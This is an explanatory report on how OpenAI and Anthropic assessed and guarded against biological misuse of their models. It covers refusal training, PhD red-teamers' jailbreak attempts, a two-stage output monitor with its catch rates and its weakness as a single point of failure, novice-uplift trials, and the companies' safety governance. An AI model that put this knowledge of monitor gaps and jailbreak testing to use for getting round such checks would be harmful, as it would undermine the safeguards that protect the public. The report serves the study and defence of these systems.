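Like Anthropic, OpenAI assumed that an attacker would have to question a model for weeks or months, so it focused on universal jailbreaks. It also prepared for models helping experts make or modify known threats, a danger outside its definition of High.

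OpenAI trained the agent to refuse all requests for help with biological weapons. For high-risk "dual-use" work, which could serve a vaccine or a weapon, the agent may give only general answers without practical detail. It can explain ordinary biology freely. Red teamers with biosafety-related PhDs then wrote prompts to break this training. The agent responded safely to 87.9% of them, compared with 77.9% for o4-mini, a smaller model that OpenAI did not classify as High. On a filtered set of risky requests resembling real use, the agent responded safely to 96.9%. Because training alone failed on about one in eight of the red teamers' prompts, OpenAI needed other safeguards to catch those failures.

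The main safeguard is a two-stage monitor that checks all of the agent's traffic, including users' messages, the agent's exchanges with outside tools and its final answers. A fast classifier first decides whether the content is about biology. If it is, a slower reasoning model decides which of the three groups it belongs to and whether the user may see it. An attacker has to get past the agent's training and both stages of the monitor.

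OpenAI also scans conversations for suspicious accounts. Automated systems and human reviewers can ban users, and in extreme cases the company may tell the police. OpenAI tested this process on two days of its red teamers' conversations, and its staff reviewed and banned the account of every red teamer who had been active. This was a fairly easy test, since the red teamers were sending many dangerous requests and were not trying to hide from the reviewers for months.

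Sixteen specialists with biosafety-related PhDs tested ChatGPT agent's safeguards by attacking them. They made 179 submissions, 16 of which exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. OpenAI said it had either fixed each of the 16 before release or decided on review that its rules allowed the content. FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests AI systems, spent 40 hours attacking the agent and found three partial weaknesses. It warned that the safeguards relied so heavily on monitoring that the monitor could be a single point of failure, but judged the agent more resistant than other models it had tested comparably. UK AISI also attacked the system before release and found weaknesses, which OpenAI patched.

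OpenAI planned a further exception to these limits for approved organisations in fields such as biodefence. Under its vetted access programme, they would get detailed answers to dual-use questions, though the model would still refuse to help with weapons. OpenAI described its protection of the model's weights only in general terms, with nothing as specific as Anthropic's 100 controls.

### What the monitor's scores mean

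OpenAI published two scores for each stage of the monitor. Recall is the share of harmful conversations it catches, and precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. The first stage had a recall of 0.960 and a precision of 0.737 at identifying biology. The second had a recall of 0.838 and a precision of 0.647 at identifying dangerous content.

Suppose that 1,000 conversations about biology reach the second stage and 100 of them are harmful. With a recall of 0.838, the monitor would catch about 84 of the harmful ones and miss 16. With a precision of 0.647, it would flag about 130 conversations in total, of which about 46 would be harmless. OpenAI deliberately chose to catch more dangerous exchanges, even though the monitor would sometimes block safe ones.

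OpenAI measured the monitor's recall of 0.838 on a deliberately hard test, which included jailbreaks that had beaten an earlier version of the monitor and borderline cases between high-risk and low-risk biology. The monitor probably does better on ordinary traffic. An attacker also needs to succeed many times. If each dangerous request had an independent 16% chance of getting through, five in a row would succeed about once in 9,000 tries. This calculation doesn't hold for a universal jailbreak, because a method that beats the monitor once is likely to beat it again.

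False alarms are likely to be a bigger problem in practice. Harmful conversations are surely much rarer than one in ten. Suppose that one in 1,000 is harmful and that the monitor wrongly flags about 5% of harmless conversations, as in the example. Among 100,000 conversations, it would catch 84 harmful ones and wrongly flag about 5,000 others. The true number of false alarms should be lower, since most harmless conversations are easier to judge than the ones in OpenAI's test. But most of the people the monitor stopped would still be researchers with legitimate questions, which helps explain why OpenAI wanted a separate arrangement for vetted organisations.

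### Which version of GPT-5 OpenAI classified, and why

GPT-5's High classification covers gpt-5-thinking, including the "pro" setting that uses more computing power on a question. OpenAI also applied the safeguards to a smaller version, gpt-5-thinking-mini. It did not list gpt-5-main, the fast model that answers most questions in ChatGPT, among the models the monitor covers.

The case for a High classification was weaker for GPT-5 than for ChatGPT agent. The agent remained the best model on the protocol test, and o3 remained the best on the test of practical knowledge. OpenAI also built a new test, TroubleshootingBench, because models might have seen published protocols in training. Scientists wrote down 52 procedures they had used themselves, changing any that came from publications, and wrote three questions about errors in each. Twelve other PhD scientists took the test, and OpenAI used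 their 80th percentile score, 36.4%, as a rough threshold. gpt-5-thinking scored highest of any model, but beat o3 by only one percentage point.

SecureBio's comparison found a similar pattern:

| SecureBio test | gpt-5-thinking | o3 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 41.4% | 42.0% | 22.6% |
| Human pathogens | 53.7% | 58.3% | 30.8% |
| Molecular biology | 48.0% | 49.2% | 32.4% |
| World-Class Biology | 47.6% | 44.1% | Not given |

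Both models did much better than the experts, who answered questions chosen to match their own fields. But gpt-5-thinking was slightly behind o3 on three of the four tests. The version of gpt-5-thinking without safety training scored 42.9% on human pathogens, about 11 points below the released version. That gap is larger than any between gpt-5-thinking and o3, so these scores cannot measure a model's ability precisely.

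GPT-5 improved so little over o3 that the argument from small gains barely applied. In August, OpenAI instead said that the model "remains on the cusp" of High and that it was applying the classification "primarily to ensure organizational readiness" for later updates that might be more capable. In July, it had argued that ChatGPT agent might already have crossed the threshold.

### Safe completions

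GPT-5 also handled dangerous requests differently. OpenAI had trained earlier models either to help fully or to refuse, depending on whether its rules allowed the request. This works when someone openly asks for a weapon, but it works badly for dual-use biology, where a student and an attacker might ask the same question in the same words.

OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give "safe completions", answers that are as helpful as OpenAI's rules allow. The model focuses more on whether its answer would be dangerous than on whether the user seems malicious. When asked about a sensitive technique, it can explain the general science and leave out the details that would make the answer usable in a laboratory. An attacker gains less by disguising a request, because the answer is limited in the same way for everybody. GPT-5 still refuses requests for help with weapons.

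OpenAI's tests suggest that this worked. gpt-5-thinking responded safely to 92.1% of the hard prompts from PhD red teamers, compared with 82.9% for o3. Red teamers who held or were studying for PhDs also compared the two models' answers to weapons-related requests, and judged GPT-5 safer 60% of the time, give or take about seven points. The results were closer when other red teamers tried to draw out as much dangerous information as possible, and o3 often revealed slightly more.

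One weakness of safe completions is that a user can collect many partial answers. OpenAI again called this risk low and cited the same novice quizzes. But the participants in those quizzes had used ChatGPT agent. OpenAI reported no new quizzes with GPT-5, which was designed to answer more of the requests that earlier models refused.

GPT-5 was also the first High model that OpenAI offered through its API, the service that lets other companies build a model into their own products. When a model is used this way, OpenAI deals with the developer and may know nothing about the developer's customers. It introduced a way for developers to label each customer anonymously, so that it could block one person without cutting off the whole product. It could also hold back an answer until the monitor had checked it, or require identity or payment details. OpenAI can apply these controls only to models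 that run on its own computers, so they do not cover the open-weight models it had released earlier that month.

OpenAI reused ChatGPT agent's monitor for GPT-5 without testing it again, but it paid 19 red teamers with biology PhDs to attack the API. In about 380 hours they reported 46 possible jailbreaks. OpenAI judged that three of these contained specific information useful for making a weapon, and said the monitor would have blocked all three. FAR.AI spent another 80 hours attacking the system and found one possible way past the monitor, but the answers it produced were much worse.

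### How OpenAI classifies its models now

High is now the usual biological classification for OpenAI's leading models. OpenAI applied it to all three GPT-5.6 models, Sol, Terra and Luna, in June 2026, including the cheapest, whereas in the 2025 GPT-5 release it had applied it only to the reasoning model. The safeguards have also expanded. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6 gets better at cybersecurity* (2026), OpenAI screens answers as the model writes them, can pause a high-risk request while a more capable model reviews it, and looks for patterns of misuse across accounts.

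OpenAI has turned the vetted access it planned in 2025 into a separate line of products. On 16 April 2026 it launched GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug development. Access was at first limited to approved business customers in the United States, and early users included the drug companies Amgen and Moderna (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research*, 2026). On 11 September, OpenAI opened the model to eligible organisations worldwide. Selected government bodies in the US and allied countries, and developers working on defences against epidemics and biological attacks, get access through a related programme, described in OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*.

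GPT-Rosalind has fewer safeguards against misuse by its users than ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), published on 3 June, the company trained that version not to refuse advanced biology questions, though it still refuses to help with weapons. OpenAI's automatic monitors block answers in real time on its main models, but not on this one. Instead, OpenAI relies chiefly on vetting applicants, who must show that they have a legitimate scientific purpose and good oversight, and that they can control who uses the model. It then watches for misuse and can withdraw access.

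This makes sense if the main danger is a novice, because few novices can pass as a pharmaceutical company. It protects less against a trained scientist at an approved organisation, who needs less help and already has access. OpenAI requires customers to guard against misuse by their own staff, but it depends on them to do it well.

The 2026 tests support the High classification more strongly than the 2025 tests did. OpenAI wrote that GPT-Rosalind-5.5's results "met our threshold for High capability", a firmer statement than it had made about ChatGPT agent or GPT-5. It also reported that the model was still below Critical. One of its tests for Critical capability asked the model to design DNA sequences that would outperform those from a free design program. OpenAI had set the threshold for concern at winning 80% of the comparisons, and GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored far below that.

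The newest version, GPT-Rosalind-6, followed on 30 October. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reported that it has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's main model, and differs only in what it will answer and who may use it. Comparing the two therefore gives an unusually direct measure of how much the safeguards withhold. On a set of questions about biological risk, Astra refused 29.2% and answered 63.3% correctly, while GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% and answered 78.3% correctly.

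OpenAI also calculated a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer, in case safety training was masking the model's knowledge. GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 85.0%, above OpenAI's 80% mark for High. The questions appear to be the set written with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, on which no OpenAI model in 2025 matched the experts' consensus score of 80%. The 85.0% is generous, since the model would probably have got some of the refused questions wrong, but the stricter score of 78.3% is still close to the mark. After this adjustment, the model passed the High mark on three of four tests. OpenAI cautioned that the tests measure particular skills and do not fully assess the model's ability to cause biological harm.

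OpenAI treats GPT-Rosalind-6 as High in biology and Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described Astra, which has the same cybersecurity rating, as the company's first model to reach Critical in that field. The eligibility rules for GPT-Rosalind-6 have not changed from the previous version. Customers must have a qualified person review the model's output before they use it in experiments, publications or important decisions.

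## Have later studies shown that such models make biological attacks easier?

No published study has shown this. The largest laboratory trial found that novices with AI did no better overall than novices with only the internet. The trial ran in the summer of 2025. Participants with AI could use Claude Opus 4 and, in the last two weeks, GPT-5, which are two of the three systems that Anthropic and OpenAI had declared. But so few people in either group succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a useful amount of help from AI.

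People often treat three separate claims as one: that the models know a great deal of biology, that they help untrained people do laboratory work, and that they make an attack more likely. A model can answer hard questions and still be little use to someone who can't keep cells alive in a dish. A person who has learned to do that would still need a motive, the materials, and a way to use what they produced.

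### What the models know

The claim about knowledge is the least disputed. The best outside evidence for it is the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), which draws on two years of tests of more than 30 systems. On a set of over 280 open-ended biology questions, people with PhDs or similar experience averaged 38%. A model first beat them in early 2024, and by late 2025 the best models scored up to 60% higher than the experts, a score of about 61%. On questions about troubleshooting biology experiments, the experts averaged 44% and the best models scored almost 90% higher, or about 83%. In mid-2025 a model first beat the experts at diagnosing laboratory problems from images, on two of three sets of questions.

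These results fit the companies' own tests, in which Opus 4 and o3 both beat specialists on virology questions. But the institute used other language models to mark the troubleshooting answers and was still working out how to check their marking. It also found that models struggled to complete a multi-step design task, although they had become good at finding the information for it.

Newer models still lose many marks on practical laboratory reasoning. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) has 149 tasks based on changes that scientists made to published procedures during real experiments. A model has to adapt a procedure and keep track of every later step that the change affects. Claude Opus 5 scored 59.2%, the highest of the nine models compared, and the others scored between 34.1% and 47.1%.

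### Whether novices do better on paper

The AI Security Institute also tested non-experts, asking them to write instructions for a sensitive laboratory procedure. The odds of writing a feasible set were 4.7 times as high for those using leading models as for those using only the internet (95% range 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are successes divided by failures, so if 20 in 100 people succeeded with the internet alone, odds 4.7 times as high would mean about 54 in 100 succeeded with a model, or 2.7 times as many.

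In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found a similarly large effect on computer-based work. Their team, mostly from SecureBio and the AI data company Scale AI, gave novices eight sets of difficult tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices who could use several mid-2025 models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (range 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four sets for which the team had expert scores. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests that the novices did not know how to get the most out of them.

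One critic, in the newsletter post *Novice Uplift?*, objected that the multiplier hides how low the scores were, about 5% without AI and 17% with it. The questions were very hard even for specialists, though. A bigger weakness is the small number of participants. Ten people from non-science backgrounds answered all six sets of written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between working with and without AI. Another 47, who had some programming experience, did the two longer kinds of task. Nobody in the study did laboratory work.

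### The laboratory trial

Earlier hands-on studies were rare, and most were small or short. Anthropic ran one in 2024 on basic biology procedures and found no evidence that Claude improved people's performance, according to Último Segundo's *Anthropic bloqueia tentativas de criar armas biológicas com IA* (2026). Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran a much larger one, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They worked mainly at Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which recruited 153 adults with at most two weeks' experience of the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, about half of them in biological subjects, so they were near or slightly below the level of a "novice" as the companies define it.

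The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. They had arranged access to models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the classifiers that normally block dangerous answers. The participants worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on five harmless tasks that stand in for steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks or which materials to use. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

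The researchers had registered their main outcome in advance: completing all three of the core tasks.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 79.7% (51 of 64) | 62.5% (40 of 64) |

On the main outcome, the AI group did very slightly worse, by a margin well within chance. It did better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest gain was in growing cells, where the difference just missed statistical significance among all participants (p = 0.059) but was significant among those who attended at least 35 sessions (p = 0.025). The AI group also succeeded at that task about six days sooner. The researchers broke four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and on 21 of them a larger share of the AI group than of the comparison group completed the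 step.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic and OpenAI, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the trial's advisory board. The researchers consulted their funders on parts of the design but gave them no authority over it. A result that favoured the AI companies' commercial interests would also have done little to justify the safeguards those companies had just adopted.

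### What the 1.4-fold estimate means

Because so few people finished, the researchers afterwards combined the results from all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI made a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

Suppose that 20 in 100 novices would succeed at such a task using only the internet. The central estimate is that 28 would succeed with AI, but the interval runs from 15, which would mean AI hindered them, to 52, more than twice as many as with the internet alone. The estimated probability that AI helped at all was 85.5%. The trial therefore doesn't prove that AI gives novices no uplift, though it does make a threefold gain on a typical task unlikely.

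The interval cannot be compared with Anthropic's 2.8-times limit for Opus 4, which applied to marks for written plans.

The estimate for the main outcome alone is even less precise, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that, with success rates around 6%, one or two lucky participants could swing the result. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds.

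Even so, the result changed some minds. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted, on average, that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish the core tasks. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, wrote in a post for METR (2026), the non-profit where he tests AI systems, that the result had surprised most of them and led several to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat.

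### Why the models did not help more

Hong and colleagues suggested that novices could not recognise a wrong answer and did not know what to ask next. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failing experiment is one of the most useful things to show a model. People who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, the AI group came to see the models as less helpful, while the other group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

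The AI Security Institute reported that, in its internal studies, novices with a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. Its report gave no success rates for these studies, and heavier users may have done better only because they were keener. The finding is a reason to doubt that the American trial settles the question, but it is much weaker evidence than a randomised trial with published numbers.

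*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a later analysis of the trial published in November 2026, puts part of the blame on the models. For this joint project of SecureBio and the research institute RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans went through the participants' notebooks and conversations. They concentrated on one task that began with a choice of materials, which participants could make entirely on a computer. The original paper had counted 56 of the 60 AI users who reached that point as having chosen correctly, but many of them had asked for several materials, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 ended up with a combination and a method that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded.

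That makes the success rate at the hands-on stage as high as 41%, where the earlier count implied about 21%. The 41% may be too high, since people who chose well may also have been better in the laboratory. But it suggests that bad advice caused some of the failures that had looked like clumsiness. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes, and that the 2025 models had performed much worse on badly worded questions. They expect a new trial could find a larger effect.

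Searches found no trial in which novices did laboratory work with 2026 models. The closest study is a planning exercise, with no laboratory work, in the *Beam Model Technical Report*, which the American developer Reflection AI issued in November 2026. The exercise had 20 participants and compared the company's Beam model with Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Both are open-weight models, meaning that anyone can download them. The difference between the two was not statistically significant, but with so few participants only a very large difference would have been.

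### The case that the danger is overstated

The likelihood of an attack depends on how many people try and how many succeed, but none of these studies measured whether AI makes anyone more likely to try. The laboratory trial covered only part of what a successful attack would take. The researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, simplified some of the tasks, and did not ask participants to carry out the tasks as one continuous project.

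Sceptics emphasise these missing stages. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, reviewed the research in September and concluded that AI mainly helps with digital tasks, while hands-on skill and physical execution remain substantial barriers. They also cited two older studies that found little or no effect. OpenAI gave GPT-4 to some of 100 participants and found at most a mild gain over using the internet alone, which was not statistically significant. RAND found no significant difference between attack plans written with and without a language model. Both studies used models that are long out of date, so they are weaker evidence than the 2025 trial.

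Hong and colleagues partly agree, writing that strong scores on knowledge tests may overestimate how much a model helps in a real laboratory. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日*, published in its Japanese edition in September 2026, reported that quite a few scientists consider the existing protections against AI-designed bioweapons sufficient. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*, from October, stated that there was no public evidence of an AI agent starting a weapons project, obtaining biological materials or releasing a pathogen on its own. That is a narrower point, since both companies were worried about people using the models.

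These findings are not a case against safeguards, and Chan and colleagues recommended several layers of protection, with developers' duties growing as their models become more capable. They also warned against judging the risk from one type of user. A person acting alone gains information but still lacks skill and equipment, whereas an organised group can divide the work and make better use of the same information. An employee with legitimate access to a laboratory can avoid many of the checks. A trial with novices working alone provides little evidence about organised groups or laboratory employees.

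*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), the broadest attempt at a scientific consensus, reached no firm conclusion. Published in February, it drew on more than 100 experts, with an advisory panel that included nominees from 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU. According to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, the experts found that AI could produce laboratory instructions and help with failed experiments, but were substantially uncertain how much this increased the real risk, given the practical barriers.

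### The case for precaution

Supporters of precaution do not need to show that an attack is likely. Anthropic has described AI-assisted biological attack as a "low-probability, high-impact" risk, according to Último Segundo's Portuguese account of the company's September 2026 announcement about scientists whose work it had blocked. An attack that killed thousands of people would be so bad that even a small increase in its probability could justify some precautions. But this reasoning needs a limit, because it would support almost any precaution against any sufficiently terrible event. Its strength depends on the burdens a precaution imposes, including hindering legitimate researchers when a filter is too broad.

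There is some evidence that violent groups will try to use chatbots. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reported University of Cambridge research, published in July 2026, which found that Boko Haram militants had used several AI tools for weapons engineering, including the design of explosive devices. Explosives are much easier to make than biological weapons, so this is evidence of interest but not much evidence of ability. One advocate, Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety, who also co-wrote the Zhang study, said in the same article that a large-scale bioweapon incident was possible within the next year. Sella Nevo, who directs RAND's Center on AI, Security, and Technology, argued more modestly in Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* that nobody knows how fast AI's biological abilities will advance or who will try to exploit them first, but that there is still time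 to build defences.

SecureBio's scientists dispute that inexperience is much of a barrier. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, published in October 2026, Jia, Bostock and Mak distinguished routine laboratory skills, which they think people can learn in days to a few months, from expert judgement, which takes years. They think the simplest route to causing harm needs only the routine skills. The 2025 trial partly supports them. More than half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells, which the organisers had expected novices to find difficult, but about 94% of the participants failed to complete the core tasks in eight weeks.

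SecureBio's argument also complicates the case for restricting AI. If novices can learn the basic skills from videos, more of them may be dangerous than people assume, but AI adds less to what they could do anyway. The companies' thresholds concern that added help. The argument supports controls on materials and equipment at least as strongly as filters on chatbots.

The argument from timing is harder to answer, because AI abilities change faster than anyone can run a good trial. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, including preparation. Developers released four new leading models during its eight weeks of laboratory work. *BioTIER* (2026), a paper on how models handle dangerous biology questions, calls such studies expensive, slow and ethically constrained. Righetti considers finding skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money, and has proposed running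 a trial about every six months to check the quicker tests that companies use for each release.

He added the condition that the company must keep control of the model. A company that runs a model on its own computers can tighten the safeguards if a later trial finds a problem, so a few months of extra risk may be tolerable, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. He also argued in the METR post that companies should build safeguards before a trial shows that they are needed, because the classifiers for dangerous biology probably took teams of engineers months to develop. Anthropic had reasoned in much the same way when it began preparing ASL-3 before testing Opus 4. Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, nine months after Anthropic released Opus 4 and three months after it released Opus 4.5.

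## What held the companies to their own rules?

In 2025 the evidence on uplift was inconclusive about whether any of the three models needed stricter safeguards, so a few people inside Anthropic and OpenAI had to use their own judgement. No outside body had to approve their decisions or the models' release.

### Who made the decisions

| | Anthropic, policy of May 2025 | OpenAI, framework of April 2025 |
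|---|---|---|
| Who makes the case | Staff write reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards, and other internal teams criticise them | Staff write similar reports, and the Safety Advisory Group reviews them and makes a recommendation |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names |
| What the board does | Receives the decision and the reports before the company goes ahead | Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them |
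| Who can change the rules | The board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | The company's leadership, after the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation |
| Outside review | A yearly check on whether the company followed its procedures | Outside testing, if the company thinks a release warrants it and good testers are available |

Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust as an independent body to keep the company accountable, partly by appointing directors. TIME had reported that the Trust would choose three of five directors by November 2024. When Opus 4 came out six months after that date, Obsolete found only four directors in total on Anthropic's website and concluded that the Trust appeared to have fallen short. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer had the power to approve releases, and Anthropic would follow the judgement of either one where the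 policy was unintentionally ambiguous.

OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of its Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms and can reappoint them. The group cannot hold up a release, because OpenAI wrote that its leaders can decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". The board's committee, formed in May 2024, is the stronger check on paper, and OpenAI (2025) described it as overseeing major model releases. OpenAI has since dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and given the work to other groups, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), a machine-written summary of press reports.

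Companies commonly work this way, with staff advising, the chief executive deciding and the board supervising. But the chief executive is also responsible for revenue and for keeping up with rivals, and holding a model back hurts both.

### What outsiders could check

Anyone with an account could test the safeguards against misuse by trying to get past them. Outsiders could also run public biology tests on the released models, but a low score might only mean that the model had refused to answer, and only the companies and a few chosen testers had access to the versions without safety training. Nobody outside the companies could see how well either one protected its model weights.

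Anthropic promised to notify the US government whenever a model needed more than ASL-2 protection, but it did not have to wait for a reply. It also promised a yearly review, which covered only procedure. A reviewer could check whether Anthropic had written its capability report and sent it to the board, but not whether the report was correct.

Employees were better placed to notice a breach, and both companies had ways for them to report one. Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns in public. In October 2024 Anthropic itself disclosed that, under its first policy, it had finished one round of tests three days late and had run some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. The disclosure is good evidence that somebody inside was checking, but readers had to take Anthropic's word that the lapses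 added minimal risk.

### Consumer-protection law as a backstop

A company that broke its own framework risked little beyond its reputation, as Obsolete pointed out in May 2025. Consumer protection law offered a limited means of enforcement. Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bans deceptive business practices, and the FTC has long used it against companies that broke their privacy policies. It could make the same argument against a developer that falsely advertised ASL-3 protections. State attorneys general enforce similar state laws, and since April 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine companies directly for misleading consumers.

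This would be a hard case to win. The FTC has to show that a claim was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. Someone who uses a chatbot to write emails may not care how well the developer guards against weapons misuse, and most of the victims of an attack would not be customers. Safety frameworks also contain many statements about what a company aims or expects to do, which are hard to prove false. Even if the FTC won, it could often only order the company to stop, since it generally cannot fine a company for a first offence under Section 5.

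These laws punish false claims, not weak safeguards. A company does not deceive anyone if it openly lowers its standard and then meets the lower one.

### Anthropic's exclusion of insiders

Anthropic changed its security standard on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Opus 4. Until then the standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees under the control of a foreign government. The new wording excluded all sophisticated insiders, so the standard no longer covered an employee with access to the weights who stole them for money or out of a grievance.

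Anthropic called this a "minor revision" to a footnote. It reasoned that the danger at the CBRN-3 threshold comes from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and that a universal jailbreak is more likely to cause this than a theft. It added that few employees could steal the model. A reader commenting on Obsolete's article saw the change as a quiet weakening of the security requirements, and the article's author agreed that it was a more significant retreat than the one he had written about.

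Anthropic's reasoning holds if a thief keeps the model or sells it to one buyer. It is much weaker if the thief posts the weights online, because one employee could then give everybody a model without safeguards. The timing of the change is also awkward. Anthropic followed its own procedure, since it published the change and its reasons and its policy required the board to approve it. But no public evidence shows whether its defences would have met the older wording. If they would not have, the edited footnote let Anthropic avoid a stopgap or a delay.

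The retreat Obsolete had written about concerned ASL-4, the level above ASL-3. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, including the tests that would give early warning. It released Opus 4 with a threshold for the next level but without those tests. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and denied that Anthropic could change its commitments at any time, because the board had to approve changes. Anthropic had announced in its March 2025 changelog that it was dropping the commitment, arguing that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels. The change was public, but few people read changelogs, and it came less than two months before the promise would have applied.

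### OpenAI's adjustment clause

OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and no comparable protection. OpenAI argued that such a release could raise the danger for everyone and limit what its own safeguards could achieve. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the release. It must also judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the adjustment publicly, and show evidence that its own safeguards remain stronger than the other developer's.

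The Decoder reported the clause alongside earlier accounts that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. The same revision removed persuasion as a risk category. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) opened by reporting that OpenAI no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that its usage rules would deal with it.

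The clause is reasonable when one company uses it, but it can leave every model poorly protected when several do. Suppose ten developers have models that novices could misuse. Each can argue that relaxing its own safeguards adds almost nothing to the danger because the other nine models are available, and if all ten act on this argument, none of the models is well protected. OpenAI's promise to keep its safeguards stronger than its rival's limits this weakening but does not prevent it, since weak safeguards are still stronger than none. OpenAI would also judge for itself whether it had met most of the conditions.

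A rival's release could influence OpenAI even without the clause, because its Safety Advisory Group also considers the risk from other companies' models when it assesses whether safeguards are good enough. OpenAI did not promise to disclose how much weight this carried in any particular decision.

Anthropic had a similar clause in a footnote, with fewer conditions. If a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its own requirements. It would then acknowledge the overall risk and put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate. It did not promise to stay more protective than the competitor. Both companies strengthened their safeguards in the summer of 2025, so neither clause affected the three declarations.

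### Whether OpenAI met its own security requirement

OpenAI's framework requires both security controls and safeguards against misuse for a High model. When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, critics objected that the company had not clearly stated whether the security controls were in place. The system card covered security in one short, general paragraph, and when OpenAI referred to its safeguards for High models, it did not make clear whether these included the security controls.

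OpenAI had reserved the right to shorten or redact its disclosures to protect safety and its intellectual property. It is fair to withhold some details for this reason, since a full description of a company's defences would help a thief. But Anthropic had published much more about its controls, so OpenAI could probably have been more specific.

A plain statement from OpenAI would not have settled much, though. The framework lists good practices, such as layered defences, strict limits on access and staff on call at all hours, but does not specify what kind of attacker they have to stop. A company could follow them all and still lose its weights to a determined criminal group. The framework also calls for regular audits by outside firms and public summaries of the main findings. Publishing such a summary with the system card would have been the most direct answer to the critics.

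Model theft got less attention than misuse. Teran, in *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, praised OpenAI's openness and its use of outside testers. Her open questions covered jailbreaks, the vetting of researchers and how quickly OpenAI could catch malicious users, but not model theft.

Nobody has shown that OpenAI failed to meet its requirement. Critics complained that outsiders could not tell whether the company had met it. The general wording also left a consumer-protection regulator with few definite claims to test.

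### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Since 2023 Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Under the 2025 version, this meant that if a new model looked at least as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security, Anthropic would pause training until that security was in place.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced this promise. It separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It mainly argued that the danger depends on what every developer does. If one careful company paused while the others carried on, it said, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose the chance to do safety research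 on leading models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

In a post explaining the change, Anthropic said it had hoped that reaching a threshold would give it strong evidence to persuade governments and other companies to act. Instead, its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. The laboratory trial had not resolved the question either. Meanwhile, governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Anthropic also doubted that it could meet the highest security levels alone, citing a RAND report that called protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". It could have defined the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but thought that this would defeat their purpose.

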